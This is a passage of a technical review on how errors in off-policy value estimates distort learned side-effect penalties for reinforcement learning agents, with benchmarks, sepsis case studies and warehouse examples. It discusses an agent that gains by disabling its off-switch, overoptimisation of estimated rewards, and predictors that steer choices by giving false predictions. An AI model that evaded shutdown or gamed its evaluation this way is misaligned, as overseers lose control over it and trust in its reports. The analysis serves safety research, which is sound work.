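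*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two estimators that tie on all the usual measures. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 (where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relationship), and a regret of 0, which means that the policy with the highest estimate is the best one. Yet one underestimates good policies, while the other overestimates bad ones and puts them on the shortlist for live trials. Kiyohara and colleagues propose a measure that also counts the spread of true values on the shortlist as a risk. In ten repetitions of a standard control task called MountainCar, the best estimator by this measure was never the best by squared error, but on another task, Hopper, it always was.

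Engineers need intervals because they don't know which kind of error they have. At λ = 1, the robot goes round only if the penalty for pushing is above 3. An interval from 3.2 to 4.8 would be enough to choose between the actions, but one from 1 to 7 would not, because it includes values on both sides of 3. A safety-critical penalty therefore needs an estimated difference of about the right size, with an interval that contains the true difference and is narrow enough to decide between actions.

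### No winner in the early comparisons

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, using eight simulated environments with horizons from 2 to 1,000 steps. They took the true value from 10,000 runs of each target policy and repeated every experiment ten times. They counted how often each method came within 10% of the most accurate one. The table lists the methods they recommended. MAGIC combines a fitted model's estimate with doubly robust estimates.

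| Method | Conditions that suited it | Share of tests near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | Badly wrong formula for the values | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Random environment, very different policies | 23.7% |
| State reweighting | Long horizon, similar policies | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with multi-step fitted Q evaluation | Badly wrong formula, ample computing power | 17.3% |
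| Multi-step fitted Q evaluation | Moderately different policies, ample computing power | 15.0% |
| Self-normalised per-decision importance sampling | Short horizon, similar policies | 4.7% |

Even the top method in the table was outside the leading group in 70% of the tests. Voloshin and colleagues also found that doubly robust methods don't always beat simpler ones, as is commonly believed. If engineers estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities badly, a plain fitted model can be more accurate than a doubly robust method. Long horizons and large differences between the policies made every method less accurate. When the policies differed greatly and there was little data, fitted models tended to be more accurate than weighting.

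These tests were easier than estimating most penalties, because the behaviour policy gave some probability to every action the target policy might take. Engineers estimating a penalty would also have to know which conditions they face. In the version published in 2021, Voloshin and colleagues note that tuning an estimator's settings is impractical because there is no true value to check against. They also warn that popular test environments are mostly deterministic, which hides some of the difficulty.

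Fu, Norouzi and colleagues released another large benchmark, DOPE, in 2021, which supplies fixed datasets and the policies to evaluate. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one half as having idealised data and the other as having more practical data. According to *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the practical half is hard because its data come from various sources while its target policies come from separate training runs, so those policies are less likely to visit the states in the data.

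Rawat cites both benchmarks as evidence that no estimator dominates and that reliability depends on coverage. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that a learned simulator from 2024, the energy-based transition model, did significantly better on DOPE than earlier methods. But DOPE scores estimators on absolute error, rank correlation and regret, none of which measures whether an interval contains the true value. A method could therefore lead the benchmark without meeting that requirement.

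### Small errors that remove a penalty

Confidence intervals can be reliable under good conditions. Rawat simulated a programme of home visits to families, with five states, known action probabilities and a true value that was known exactly. With 1,000 records of eight decisions each, 95% intervals from importance sampling and the doubly robust method contained the true value in 94% to 95% of 1,000 repetitions.

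The methods differed more in accuracy over longer horizons. With 500 records of 64 decisions, the typical error was 285% of the true value for whole-trajectory importance sampling, 124% for the doubly robust method and 2.6% for a fitted model. The fitted model was this accurate because its structure was exactly right. When Rawat gave it a wrong structure, in a test with 16 decisions, its bias rose from 0.001 to 0.377. The doubly robust method remained nearly unbiased when either the model or the action probabilities were wrong. But with wrong probabilities, its typical error rose from 0.76 to 6.4, so an engineer with only one log could still get a very inaccurate estimate.

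A second simulation by Rawat shows how an apparently small error can matter more for a penalty than for a value. A shop decides what discount to offer each of 40 successive customers. Customers come to expect the discounts they have seen, so frequent offers reduce later demand at full price. The estimators valued six pricing policies from logs of 500 trajectories, in ten repetitions. The best policy, which mostly charged full price, had a true value of 3.95, and the worst had a true value of 3.61.

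One log came from a randomised trial that chose every discount at random. It contained many examples of every action but almost no long runs of full prices, so customers' expectations stayed near the middle of the range. The full-price policy spent 75% of its time at expectations lower than 99% of those in the log. The effective sample size for evaluating this policy was about 1.5 out of 500 trajectories. Fitted Q evaluation ranked the six policies no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.04.

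A second log came from a single existing policy with some random exploration, and the correlation was −0.33. A third log of the same size came from seven past policies that had each kept customers' expectations at a different level. With this log, the correlation rose to 0.70 and the effective sample size for the full-price policy rose to 69, but per-decision importance sampling still ranked the policies no better than chance.

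With the randomised log, fitted Q evaluation undervalued the full-price policy by only 6%. The table applies Rawat's average errors to a hypothetical penalty that would measure how much worse a policy is than never discounting, the natural equivalent of doing nothing. It covers one policy that chooses discounts at random and another that maximises immediate profit.

| Source of the estimate | Penalty for random discounts | Penalty for maximising immediate profit |
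|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Randomised log | 0.10 | 0 |
| Log from seven past policies | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With the randomised log, the fitted function undervalued the baseline and overvalued the policy that maximised immediate profit. The two errors added up, so the penalty vanished. The function still passed Rawat's routine check, which required it to value each log's own behaviour policy to within 0.05 on average. That check did not reveal the errors because it covers only the situations the behaviour policy reaches.

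### Narrow intervals around wrong values

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) tested intervals on real logs from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. The shop had recommended items from a list of about 80, using a random policy and a policy that learned from clicks. Because both policies had run, the researchers could compare estimates of the learning policy's click rate with its actual rate, 0.420%. A fitted model gave a 95% interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, entirely above the actual rate. The intervals from weighting methods contained the actual rate but were about 20 times wider.

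The miss is weak evidence. The public sample has about 10,000 impressions, so a rate of 0.420% amounts to about 42 clicks, and chance could easily move it by 0.1 percentage points. The interval missed by only 0.018 points. Its narrow width is stronger evidence, because measuring the click rate directly from 10,000 impressions would give an interval about 0.25 points wide, seven times as wide as the one the fitted model gave without any data from running the policy.

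In other tests, the true value was known exactly. Lee and colleagues turned a dataset of forest types into a decision problem in which each action is a guess at one of seven types and a correct guess earns 1. The log contains random guesses, but the dataset contains the right answers, so the true value of any policy is its accuracy. With 15,000 records, the fitted model's interval ran from 67.9% to 68.8%, but the true value was 72.9%. The weighting and doubly robust intervals were about six times wider and contained the true value. The same thing happened with a dataset of handwritten digits.

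In a further test on synthetic records, the fitted model's error stayed at about 0.10 as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records. Its estimate was the least accurate but had the narrowest interval, only about 0.017 wide, which could mislead engineers who had only the log. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that is too simple for the problem and has too little relevant data, and they say a richer model can reduce them.

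All these tests involved single decisions, known action probabilities and no hidden causes, so they left out most of the problems that make a penalty hard to estimate.

### Hidden causes in debt collection

*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden causes to a simulator of debt collection. Each month, a lender decides whether to contact a borrower by text message, app, phone or home visit, and what discount to offer. Some borrowers have hidden difficulties that make them less likely to pay. In one version, the lender's staff visit these borrowers more often because of their difficulties. In the control version, the difficulties still affect payment but not the choice of contact.

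Each log covered a million loans. Prado and colleagues found the true value of each policy by simulating three more populations of a million borrowers. They scored each policy by the debt recovered within nine months, minus the initial discount. The policies differed only in the first action, and the lender's usual policy was followed after that, so the tests avoided the problem of long horizons.

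In the control version, the doubly robust method's average error for a policy of always visiting was between 1 and 4 dollars per decision. When hidden difficulties influenced the visits, the method undervalued the same policy by about 57 dollars, or a fifth of its true value. At the strongest influence tested, the error was 121 dollars, or 44%. The estimated value of text messages, which depended much less on the hidden difficulties, had no detectable error.

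The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In the control version, the doubly robust intervals did so in 17 to 19 of 20 runs for each policy tested. With hidden influence, the intervals for the visiting policy contained it in only 2 of 20 runs.

Comparing estimators didn't reveal the problem. Five methods that sorted borrowers into a simple table of categories gave almost identical estimates, because their formulas become nearly the same calculation when applied to such a table. More flexible models that used 15 recorded attributes disagreed with one another in both versions of the simulator, and they undervalued visits by about as much as the table-based methods did.

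Prado and colleagues also found that a fitted model's interval can be far too narrow when researchers use a common shortcut, which is to fit the model once and resample only its predictions. Even in the control version, this gave intervals about one dollar wide that contained the true value in at most 2 of 20 runs. Refitting the model to every new sample widened the intervals to between 59 and 86 dollars, and they contained the true value in 18 or 19 of the 20 runs. But refitting didn't help with hidden influence, because it accounts for random error but not bias.

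These results also show that an estimate can rank a policy correctly and still get the size of its penalty wrong. Visiting was the worst of four policies by the lender's score, so undervaluing it didn't change its rank. If a penalty measured how much worse a policy was than the lender's existing practice, however, the error would change the penalty. In one of the two simulated worlds, existing practice was worth 288 dollars and visiting 271, so the correct penalty would be 17 dollars. The doubly robust estimate would make it about 75.

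When Prado and colleagues instead counted the cash received, without subtracting the cost of each contact, visiting became the best policy. In the same world, visiting brought in about 17 dollars more than existing practice, so the right penalty was 0, but the estimate would put the penalty at about 32. The error now also affected the ranking. In the control versions of the two worlds, the doubly robust method picked the best policy in 11 and 8 of 20 runs. With hidden influence, it did so in 1 and 0.

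The lender had also chosen a small share of actions at random. Estimates from those decisions alone had no detectable bias, and their intervals for the visiting policy contained the true value in 17 and 19 of 20 runs despite the hidden influence. But only about 1,300 of the roughly 59,000 random decisions in each log matched any one policy, so the intervals were about 185 dollars wide, too wide to measure a penalty of 17 dollars. Prado and colleagues did not calibrate their simulator to a real lender, so the sizes of these errors may be different in practice.

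### Sepsis treatment

The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. It learned from intensive-care records how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give each patient every four hours. Nobody treated patients according to its advice, so the researchers used importance sampling to estimate what would have happened, and reported that its policy was reliably better than the doctors'. They also found that, in a second set of hospital records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched its recommendations.

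The second finding doesn't show that the recommendations were good. Less ill patients need less treatment and are more likely to survive. If the doctors and the system both choose low doses for them, matching doses will be associated with low mortality even if the system gives bad advice about the sickest patients.

Long horizons are a problem for the importance-sampling estimate. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each decision, only about one patient in 260,000 would receive it every time. If they chose it 80% of the time, about one in 55 would. The AI Clinician learned from about 17,000 admissions, so the estimate could be based on hundreds of patients or almost none, depending on how often doctors chose the recommended dose.

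In 2019, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, urged readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors, how large the effective sample size was, and whether the system would behave as intended with future patients. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors co-wrote it. The same year, Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment at all.

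Later work hasn't established the true value either. Rawat says that retrospective studies of sepsis treatment are not evidence that following the recommendations would improve patients' outcomes. Rawat's 2026 review of reinforcement learning systems in use lists no confirmed deployment in healthcare.

Researchers turned the AI Clinician's method into a benchmark called ICU-Sepsis, which simulates patients using probabilities estimated from hospital records. Its 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments make 17,825 combinations. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that only 2,238 of these were common enough in the records for the benchmark's designers to estimate what happens next. For the rest, the benchmark assumes that the treatment works like the average of the common treatments in the same state.

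Under that assumption, choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the 78.2% for the doctors' policy. If every rare treatment were fatal instead, the rates would be 0.8% for random choice and 41.6% for the doctors' policy. The doctors' rate falls so far because 48% of patients treated under their policy receive at least one rare treatment. If rare treatments could also be better than common ones, the doctors' survival rate in the benchmark could be as high as 89.2%.

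Hospital records show how many of the doctors' own patients survived, so a penalty that uses current practice as its baseline needs a model only for the new policy. Without an assumption about rare treatments, Alif and colleagues could settle only 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy used such treatments.

To test their approach against known answers, Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator and from a simulator that generated small artificial problems at random. For each policy, they calculated an interval between its value if rare treatments were fatal and its value if those treatments were average. Among policies that used rare treatments, these intervals contained the true value in 76% of cases on the sepsis simulator and 49% on the artificial problems.

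Most of the error came from the common treatments. The intervals accounted for uncertainty about rare treatments but not for error in the estimated effects of common ones. When Alif and colleagues replaced those estimates with the true probabilities on the sepsis simulator, the intervals contained the true value in 98% of cases.

These intervals also didn't cover errors caused by leaving out a relevant variable. When the benchmark left out whether patients had diabetes, 44% of the comparisons that the intervals appeared to settle were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it recorded everything.

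Alif and colleagues also calculated intervals with a strict 95% guarantee for the effects of common treatments, using between 2,000 and 10,000 simulated hospital stays. The intervals always contained the true value, but they spanned 94% of the possible range on the sepsis simulator and all of it on the artificial problems. They did not resolve any comparison between two policies. With intervals that wide, engineers could not rule out either a penalty of zero or one close to the maximum.

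## How do estimation errors change what the agent does?

Engineers can report a penalty estimate as an interval, but training the agent requires a single number. An error in that number can make the agent avoid harmless actions, take harmful ones, or behave no differently. The effect depends on how the penalty combines the value estimates and on how widely training searches for policies with low estimated harm.

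### Small differences between large values

A penalty often subtracts one large value from another that is almost equal to it. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, after training on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% in one of the two Q-values is enough to reverse their order.

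Long horizons make this worse because one action usually changes only a small part of the total value. In the earlier off-switch example, the penalty of 1 was the difference between values of 250 and 249. If each value has an independent error of 1%, the typical error in the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, more than three times the penalty.

### Noise that raises every penalty except the no-op's

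Attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value of each difference, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Suppose an action changes nothing, and the Q-values of the action and the no-op have independent, normally distributed errors ε₁ and ε₂ with a standard deviation of 1. The difference averages 0, but its absolute value averages

E| ε₁ − ε₂ | = 2/√π ≈ 1.13.

Using more auxiliary rewards makes the penalty less variable but doesn't reduce its bias. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) defines the penalty as the average change across all auxiliary rewards. With 30 auxiliary rewards and independent errors, the standard deviation of this average falls from 0.85 to 0.16, but its mean stays at 1.13. Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, halves the bias to 0.56.

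The bias shrinks as the true difference grows.

| True difference | Average estimated penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 4.00 |

Engineers therefore can't correct the penalty by subtracting 1.13 from every estimate, because that would understate serious damage. The noise also makes slightly harmful actions harder to tell from harmless ones, because a true difference of 1 raises the average penalty by only 0.27.

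The no-op always has a penalty of 0, because its estimate is subtracted from itself. Estimation errors therefore put every other action at a disadvantage, which makes the agent too timid. In the earlier example with three auxiliary rewards, λ was 10 and the scale was 20. The table shows the average effect if every Q-value has an independent error with standard deviation 3 and the scale stays correct.

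| Action | Task reward | Total with true values | Average total with noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 8 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Go round | 5 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The noise turns going round from the best choice into the worst, because it adds about 4 points to the penalty for going round but only 2 to the penalty for pushing, which was already large. Pushing and waiting are almost tied, so the same errors can make the robot either idle or harmful.

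### Errors that cancel

If both estimates contain the same error, subtracting one from the other removes it. When the errors have correlation ρ, the average penalty for a harmless action is 1.13 × √(1 − ρ), or 0.36 at ρ = 0.9. A single network that estimates both values will often make similar errors in both, which makes the agent less timid.

But a function that gives similar values to similar inputs can also remove a real difference. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain that regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise, pushes estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Suppose engineers fit the loss caused by pushing with ridge regression, a common form of regularisation. With n recorded pushes and a regularisation strength of 12, the estimated loss averages

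true loss × n / (n + 12).

With four recorded pushes, the penalty falls from 4 shipments to 1. At λ = 1 the robot pushes, because pushing now earns 7 points and going round earns 5. Raising the average penalty above 3, so that going round scores higher, would take more than 36 recorded pushes.

The same thing can happen at the start of training. In Turner and colleagues' method, the agent learns the auxiliary Q-values at the same time as its behaviour. If these values all start out equal, every difference is 0, so no penalty restrains the agent until it has learned something about the consequences of its actions.

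### Choosing the policy that looks safest

So far we have considered errors in the estimates for fixed actions, but training also selects among policies, and it favours those whose harm is underestimated. Suppose 100 policies each cause 10 units of harm, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the 100 estimates is 7.5 on average. With 1,000 policies, the lowest is 6.8 on average.

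Researchers have called this effect the winner's curse for decades. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it to auctions, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize, and to managers who are disappointed by the projects they choose. The upward bias from taking the maximum Q-value is another case.

Favoring actions with low estimated penalties can also undo the upward bias that comes from taking absolute values. Suppose 100 actions each have a true penalty of 4 on one auxiliary reward, and the error in each Q-value has a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is 4.00, but the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 1.5 on average. An agent can therefore overestimate the penalty for most actions while underestimating it for the one it chooses.

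Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated penalty favors those with little data. Suppose 50 policies have standard errors of 1 and another 50, with less data, have standard errors of 3. The lowest estimate in the first group averages 2.2 below the true value, and the lowest in the second averages 6.7 below, so the policy that looks safest will almost always be one that the engineers have measured badly.

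The same bias occurs in practice in constrained reinforcement learning. Methods in this field are designed to keep an agent's total cost below a limit. They raise the penalty weight λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 12 and the estimate is 9, the method lowers λ when it should raise it. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard method's cost estimates with averages from 100 test runs of the current policy. The method severely underestimated costs, and its policies often exceeded the limit.

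Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, used 1,000 runs for each comparison and found that two other standard methods consistently underestimated costs, which led agents towards dangerous states. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates as one reason agents exceed cost limits. In all this work the agent runs the policy whose cost it estimates, so new data can expose an error, but an estimate for a baseline that is never run can't be corrected this way.

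### Why training finds more errors than a short list would

Training searches far more than 100 policies. Suppose a policy makes 50 decisions, each between two equally harmful options, and the estimated harm of each option has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. For a policy fixed in advance, the total error is typically about 7. An agent that always picks the option with the lower estimate understates its harm by an average of 0.56 per decision, or 28 in total. By comparing 100 estimates, it has in effect chosen from 2⁵⁰ policies, about a million billion.

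Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective and then changes all the parameters at once. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters and the true harm is the same for all nearby parameter values, but the estimated harm has a random slope of about 1 along each parameter. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes the estimate by about 1, while a step of the same length in the steepest downward direction lowers it by about 100, even though the true harm stays the same.

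The search also moves the agent away from the data that supported the estimate. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a single setting between 0 and 1. In a version with made-up numbers, the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 20 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at 1. The engineers have unlimited data from randomly chosen settings and fit a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is only 1.2, because just 1% of the data comes from the region where the outcome falls, and errors there barely affect the average. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses 1, where the line predicts 19.9 and the true outcome is 0.

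Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee resettlement so that no assignment of people to 43 locations could raise the employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to find the best assignment for 1,000 more, and estimated its benefit from the same models. One widely cited method produced estimated gains of about 60%. Importance weighting was unbiased, but its estimates varied too much to show that the gains were false. The simulation doesn't show that real resettlement programmes fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of that method established gains on real data using estimates that don't rely on such models.

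Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from policies learned from data, 53 used a fitted model to estimate the benefit, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy.

When an agent optimises an estimated reward more strongly, the true reward can rise at first and then fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the estimated reward lowers the true one. It describes a 2023 experiment in which true reward rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with a few possible outputs. The true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.67 as optimisation strengthens, and then falls to 0.40 because the estimate overrates some rare, poor outputs.

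Staying close to the starting point would prevent that fall, but it doesn't help if the error is also close to the starting point. In a second version of the example, the estimate overrates an output that was already common. A search restricted to stay close then reached an estimated reward of 0.87 while the true reward fell to 0.04.

Average accuracy therefore matters less than accuracy for the policies that training will favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied rewards for language models and found that ranking the best 10% of answers correctly was almost enough for good results under moderate optimisation, even if the rest were ranked wrongly. When the errors were among the highest-scoring answers, performance looked acceptable at first and then collapsed. For a penalty, the corresponding policies are those with high task reward and low estimated harm. An agent trained without the penalty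 may never have run them.

### Checking a policy on fresh data

The obvious protection is to evaluate the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with 100 equally harmful policies, a new estimate for the chosen policy would average 10 again. But one common way of splitting the data makes the problem worse.

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested offline evaluation on rules that treat the fraction of people with the highest predicted benefit. When a rule was learned and evaluated on the same data, the doubly robust estimate was 6% to 39% too high in all eight settings with known effects. The usual remedy, cross-fitting, keeps the rule fixed and fits the outcome model on separate parts of the data. It increased the overestimate by 16% to 36%.

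In a made-up example, everyone in a selected group would have an outcome of 10 if treated. Half of them were treated, and the rule selected the group because the treated half's recorded outcomes averaged 12 by luck.

- A model fitted to these same records absorbs some of the luck. Suppose it predicts 11 for the treated people and 10 for the others, an average of 10.5. The recorded outcomes exceed its predictions by 1 in the treated half, and each has a weight of 2, so the correction adds 1. The estimate is 11.5.
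- A cross-fitted model hasn't seen these outcomes and correctly predicts 10 for everyone. The correction is now 2, and the estimate is 12.

The better model gives the worse estimate because the group was selected using outcomes that were affected by luck. When the model is cross-fitted, the correction still uses those outcomes.

Li found that the data had to be split at the level of whole policies. Engineers learn a policy from one part of the data, evaluate it on another part, then swap the parts and repeat. This reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. However, this method measures how well the learning procedure works on average, which may differ from the value of the final policy learned from all the data. The tests covered only single decisions with two actions and simulated logs, and seven of the eight settings described the same group of people.

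Holding out data works only if the estimator is reliable on new data. In Bastani and colleagues' straight-line example, a second unlimited dataset gives the same line and the same false prediction. Li's doubly robust estimator could correct a wrong model because the probability of every recorded action was known, but over 50 decisions that correction would usually be too noisy to help.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers adjust the training after each evaluation, they begin to select policies that score well by chance on the evaluation data too. One response is to widen the interval to allow for every policy they might have chosen. In a bound from *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), the main term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. At 95% confidence, going from one policy to 1,000 increases that term by about 74%.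 Cho and colleagues warn that such corrections, and ordinary data splitting, often fail to confirm real improvements when effects are small and there are many policies to compare.

Their method uses all the data for both purposes but limits how much any single record can influence the choice, so the choice can't depend heavily on luck. In tests on text-message notifications, it detected acceptable policies up to four times as often as other methods with the same guarantee. It requires data from a randomised experiment on single decisions and a finite list of policies, whereas a neural network can represent an unlimited number.

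### Predictors that favour predictable actions

An estimate can also affect which outcomes it is later checked against. Engineers often score a predictor by its accuracy, but they can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes. The predictor may then score better if its predictions steer the agent towards actions with predictable results. Hudson raises this concern about the network in the corrigibility transformation that estimates the value of refusing an update.

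Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example based on work by Othman and Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. The agent takes whichever action has the higher predicted chance, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With honest predictions the agent takes A, and the expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

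If the predictor instead gives A only a 20% chance, the agent takes B, and the expected score rises to

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Nobody takes A, so the false prediction is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one predictor and the agent always takes the action with the best prediction, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

Regression on a fixed log doesn't create this incentive, because the predictions can't change the log. The incentive can arise if training accounts for how predictions affect the agent's choices, if developers keep whichever predictions score best in use, or if the predictor searches for predictions with high expected scores.

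To fix this, Hudson uses two predictors and gives each its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the agent towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. Suppose one predictor again gives A a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%, and the agent acts on the more favourable prediction for each action. The agent then takes A, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.916 − (−0.693) = −0.223. Hudson proves that when both predictors know the true probabilities, the agent takes the best action in every equilibrium and both predictors are honest about that action.

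In a test with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors trained this way stayed accurate, while predictors trained alone learned to steer the choice. The method also reduced steering that a predictor had already learned. Hudson tested the method only in this small artificial setting, and the proofs assume that both predictors have the same information.

The predictors have a strict incentive to be accurate only about the action the agent takes, but the penalty also depends on the value of the baseline, which the agent doesn't take. To give them a strict incentive to be accurate about the baseline too, the agent would sometimes have to choose it at random. This is easy if the baseline is waiting, but if it is refusing a correction, some refusals would have to be allowed. Competition between the predictors also doesn't remove unintentional errors. If both make the same error, each scores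 0.

### When the ranking survives

Many estimation errors don't change what the agent does. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that the agent's choice stays the same if every Q-value is wrong by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. When the gap is small, the agent is more likely to choose the wrong action but loses little value by doing so, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out. The most damaging errors are therefore about the same size as the gap. But an action much worse than the best can still look best if it leads to a region where the estimates are badly biased, according to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016).

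The agent trades the penalty off against task reward, so the penalty still needs to be roughly the right size, as the earlier tests showed. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about costs that are compared with a fixed limit.

The warehouse example shows how much error the choice can absorb. The true penalty is 4 for pushing and 0 for going round. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to e shipments in either direction, while waiting has a penalty of exactly 0. The robot goes round for certain only if

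e < 2 − 1.5/λ, so that pushing doesn't look better, and

e < 4/λ, so that waiting doesn't look better.

At λ = 1, the first condition allows errors of up to 0.5 shipments. Raising λ to 10 increases that limit to 1.85 but lowers the second condition's limit to 0.4, so a false penalty above 0.4 for going round would make the robot wait. At λ = 2.75, the best compromise, both conditions allow errors of up to about 1.45. But the engineers would have to know the true penalties to find that weight.

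## What happened when such penalties were learned from data?

Researchers who tested these penalties usually reported how their agents behaved, not how accurate the estimated values were. Good behaviour is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent can make the right choice despite large errors in those values. Among the main experiments, only the one on recommender systems compared estimated scores with true ones.

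### Small grids

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five small grids. In two, an agent that took the shortest path to the goal did damage by pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In a third, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch. The last two checked for offsetting and interference. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a separate score that the agent never saw, and subtracted 2 points from it for any damage.

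The agent learned Q-values for 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. It moved at random for 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, then spent 2,000 more episodes mostly following its penalised policy. Few penalties could be learned from better data. The agent took up to 80,000 random steps in a world with a few dozen states, and every episode started afresh, so it could try almost everything many times, including wedging the crate.

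The learned penalty worked in four of the five grids, while an agent without a penalty avoided damage in only two. Five auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate grid. Results there were best with a discount factor of about 0.996 and got worse as it approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more data to learn. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 250 steps at 0.996 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. With low discount factors, the values depended so heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a large penalty. Turner and colleagues inferred the learning difficulty from the agent's behaviour and didn't report the errors in the Q-values.

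The learned penalty failed in the off-switch grid, but poor estimates were not the cause. Turner and colleagues gave the same learned Q-values to a second agent, which left the switch alone. This agent had a perfect model of the grid and compared outcomes after several idle steps instead of one.

The earlier off-switch example shows why the comparison matters. Disabling the switch had a penalty of 1 and the scale was 249, so at the default λ of 0.67 the agent loses about 0.003 points. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all auxiliary rewards, which leaves 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 points for finishing the task. The agent therefore gains by disabling the switch, and more accurate Q-values would not have prevented this. If the comparison is instead with being shut down, the agent loses about 0.67 points for disabling the switch and does better by accepting shutdown.

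Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) later removed estimation error from the penalty in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* by calculating the auxiliary values exactly from a known model of the crate and person grids. They let the agent act for ten steps, then gave it a new goal and measured how well it could do from there. Over 1,000 random goals, the penalised agent beat an unpenalised one 78% of the time in the crate grid but only 49% of the time in the person grid. The researchers could not explain the difference.

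When the goal was the designers' intended one, reaching the target without doing damage, the penalised agent did far better in both grids. An exact penalty can therefore prevent the damage designers want to avoid without reliably preserving the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The study doesn't show how much estimation error had worsened the earlier agents' performance, because it also used a different penalty weight, fewer auxiliary rewards and episodes that continued after the agent reached the goal.

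### A larger world and a frozen estimate

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and careless moves can destroy green patterns that have no effect on its reward.

The benchmark scores side effects by running a copy of the level without the agent and measuring how much its green cells differ from those the agent leaves behind. Wainwright and Eckersley warn against also using this score in training, since an agent could then learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

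*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary reward. On most tasks, training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the resulting images into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, an agent pursued the auxiliary reward while a second network learned its Q-values.
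3. The researchers froze the Q-values and trained a new agent on the penalised task reward for 3.9 million steps, raising λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

| Task | Side effects, compared with the unpenalised agent | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
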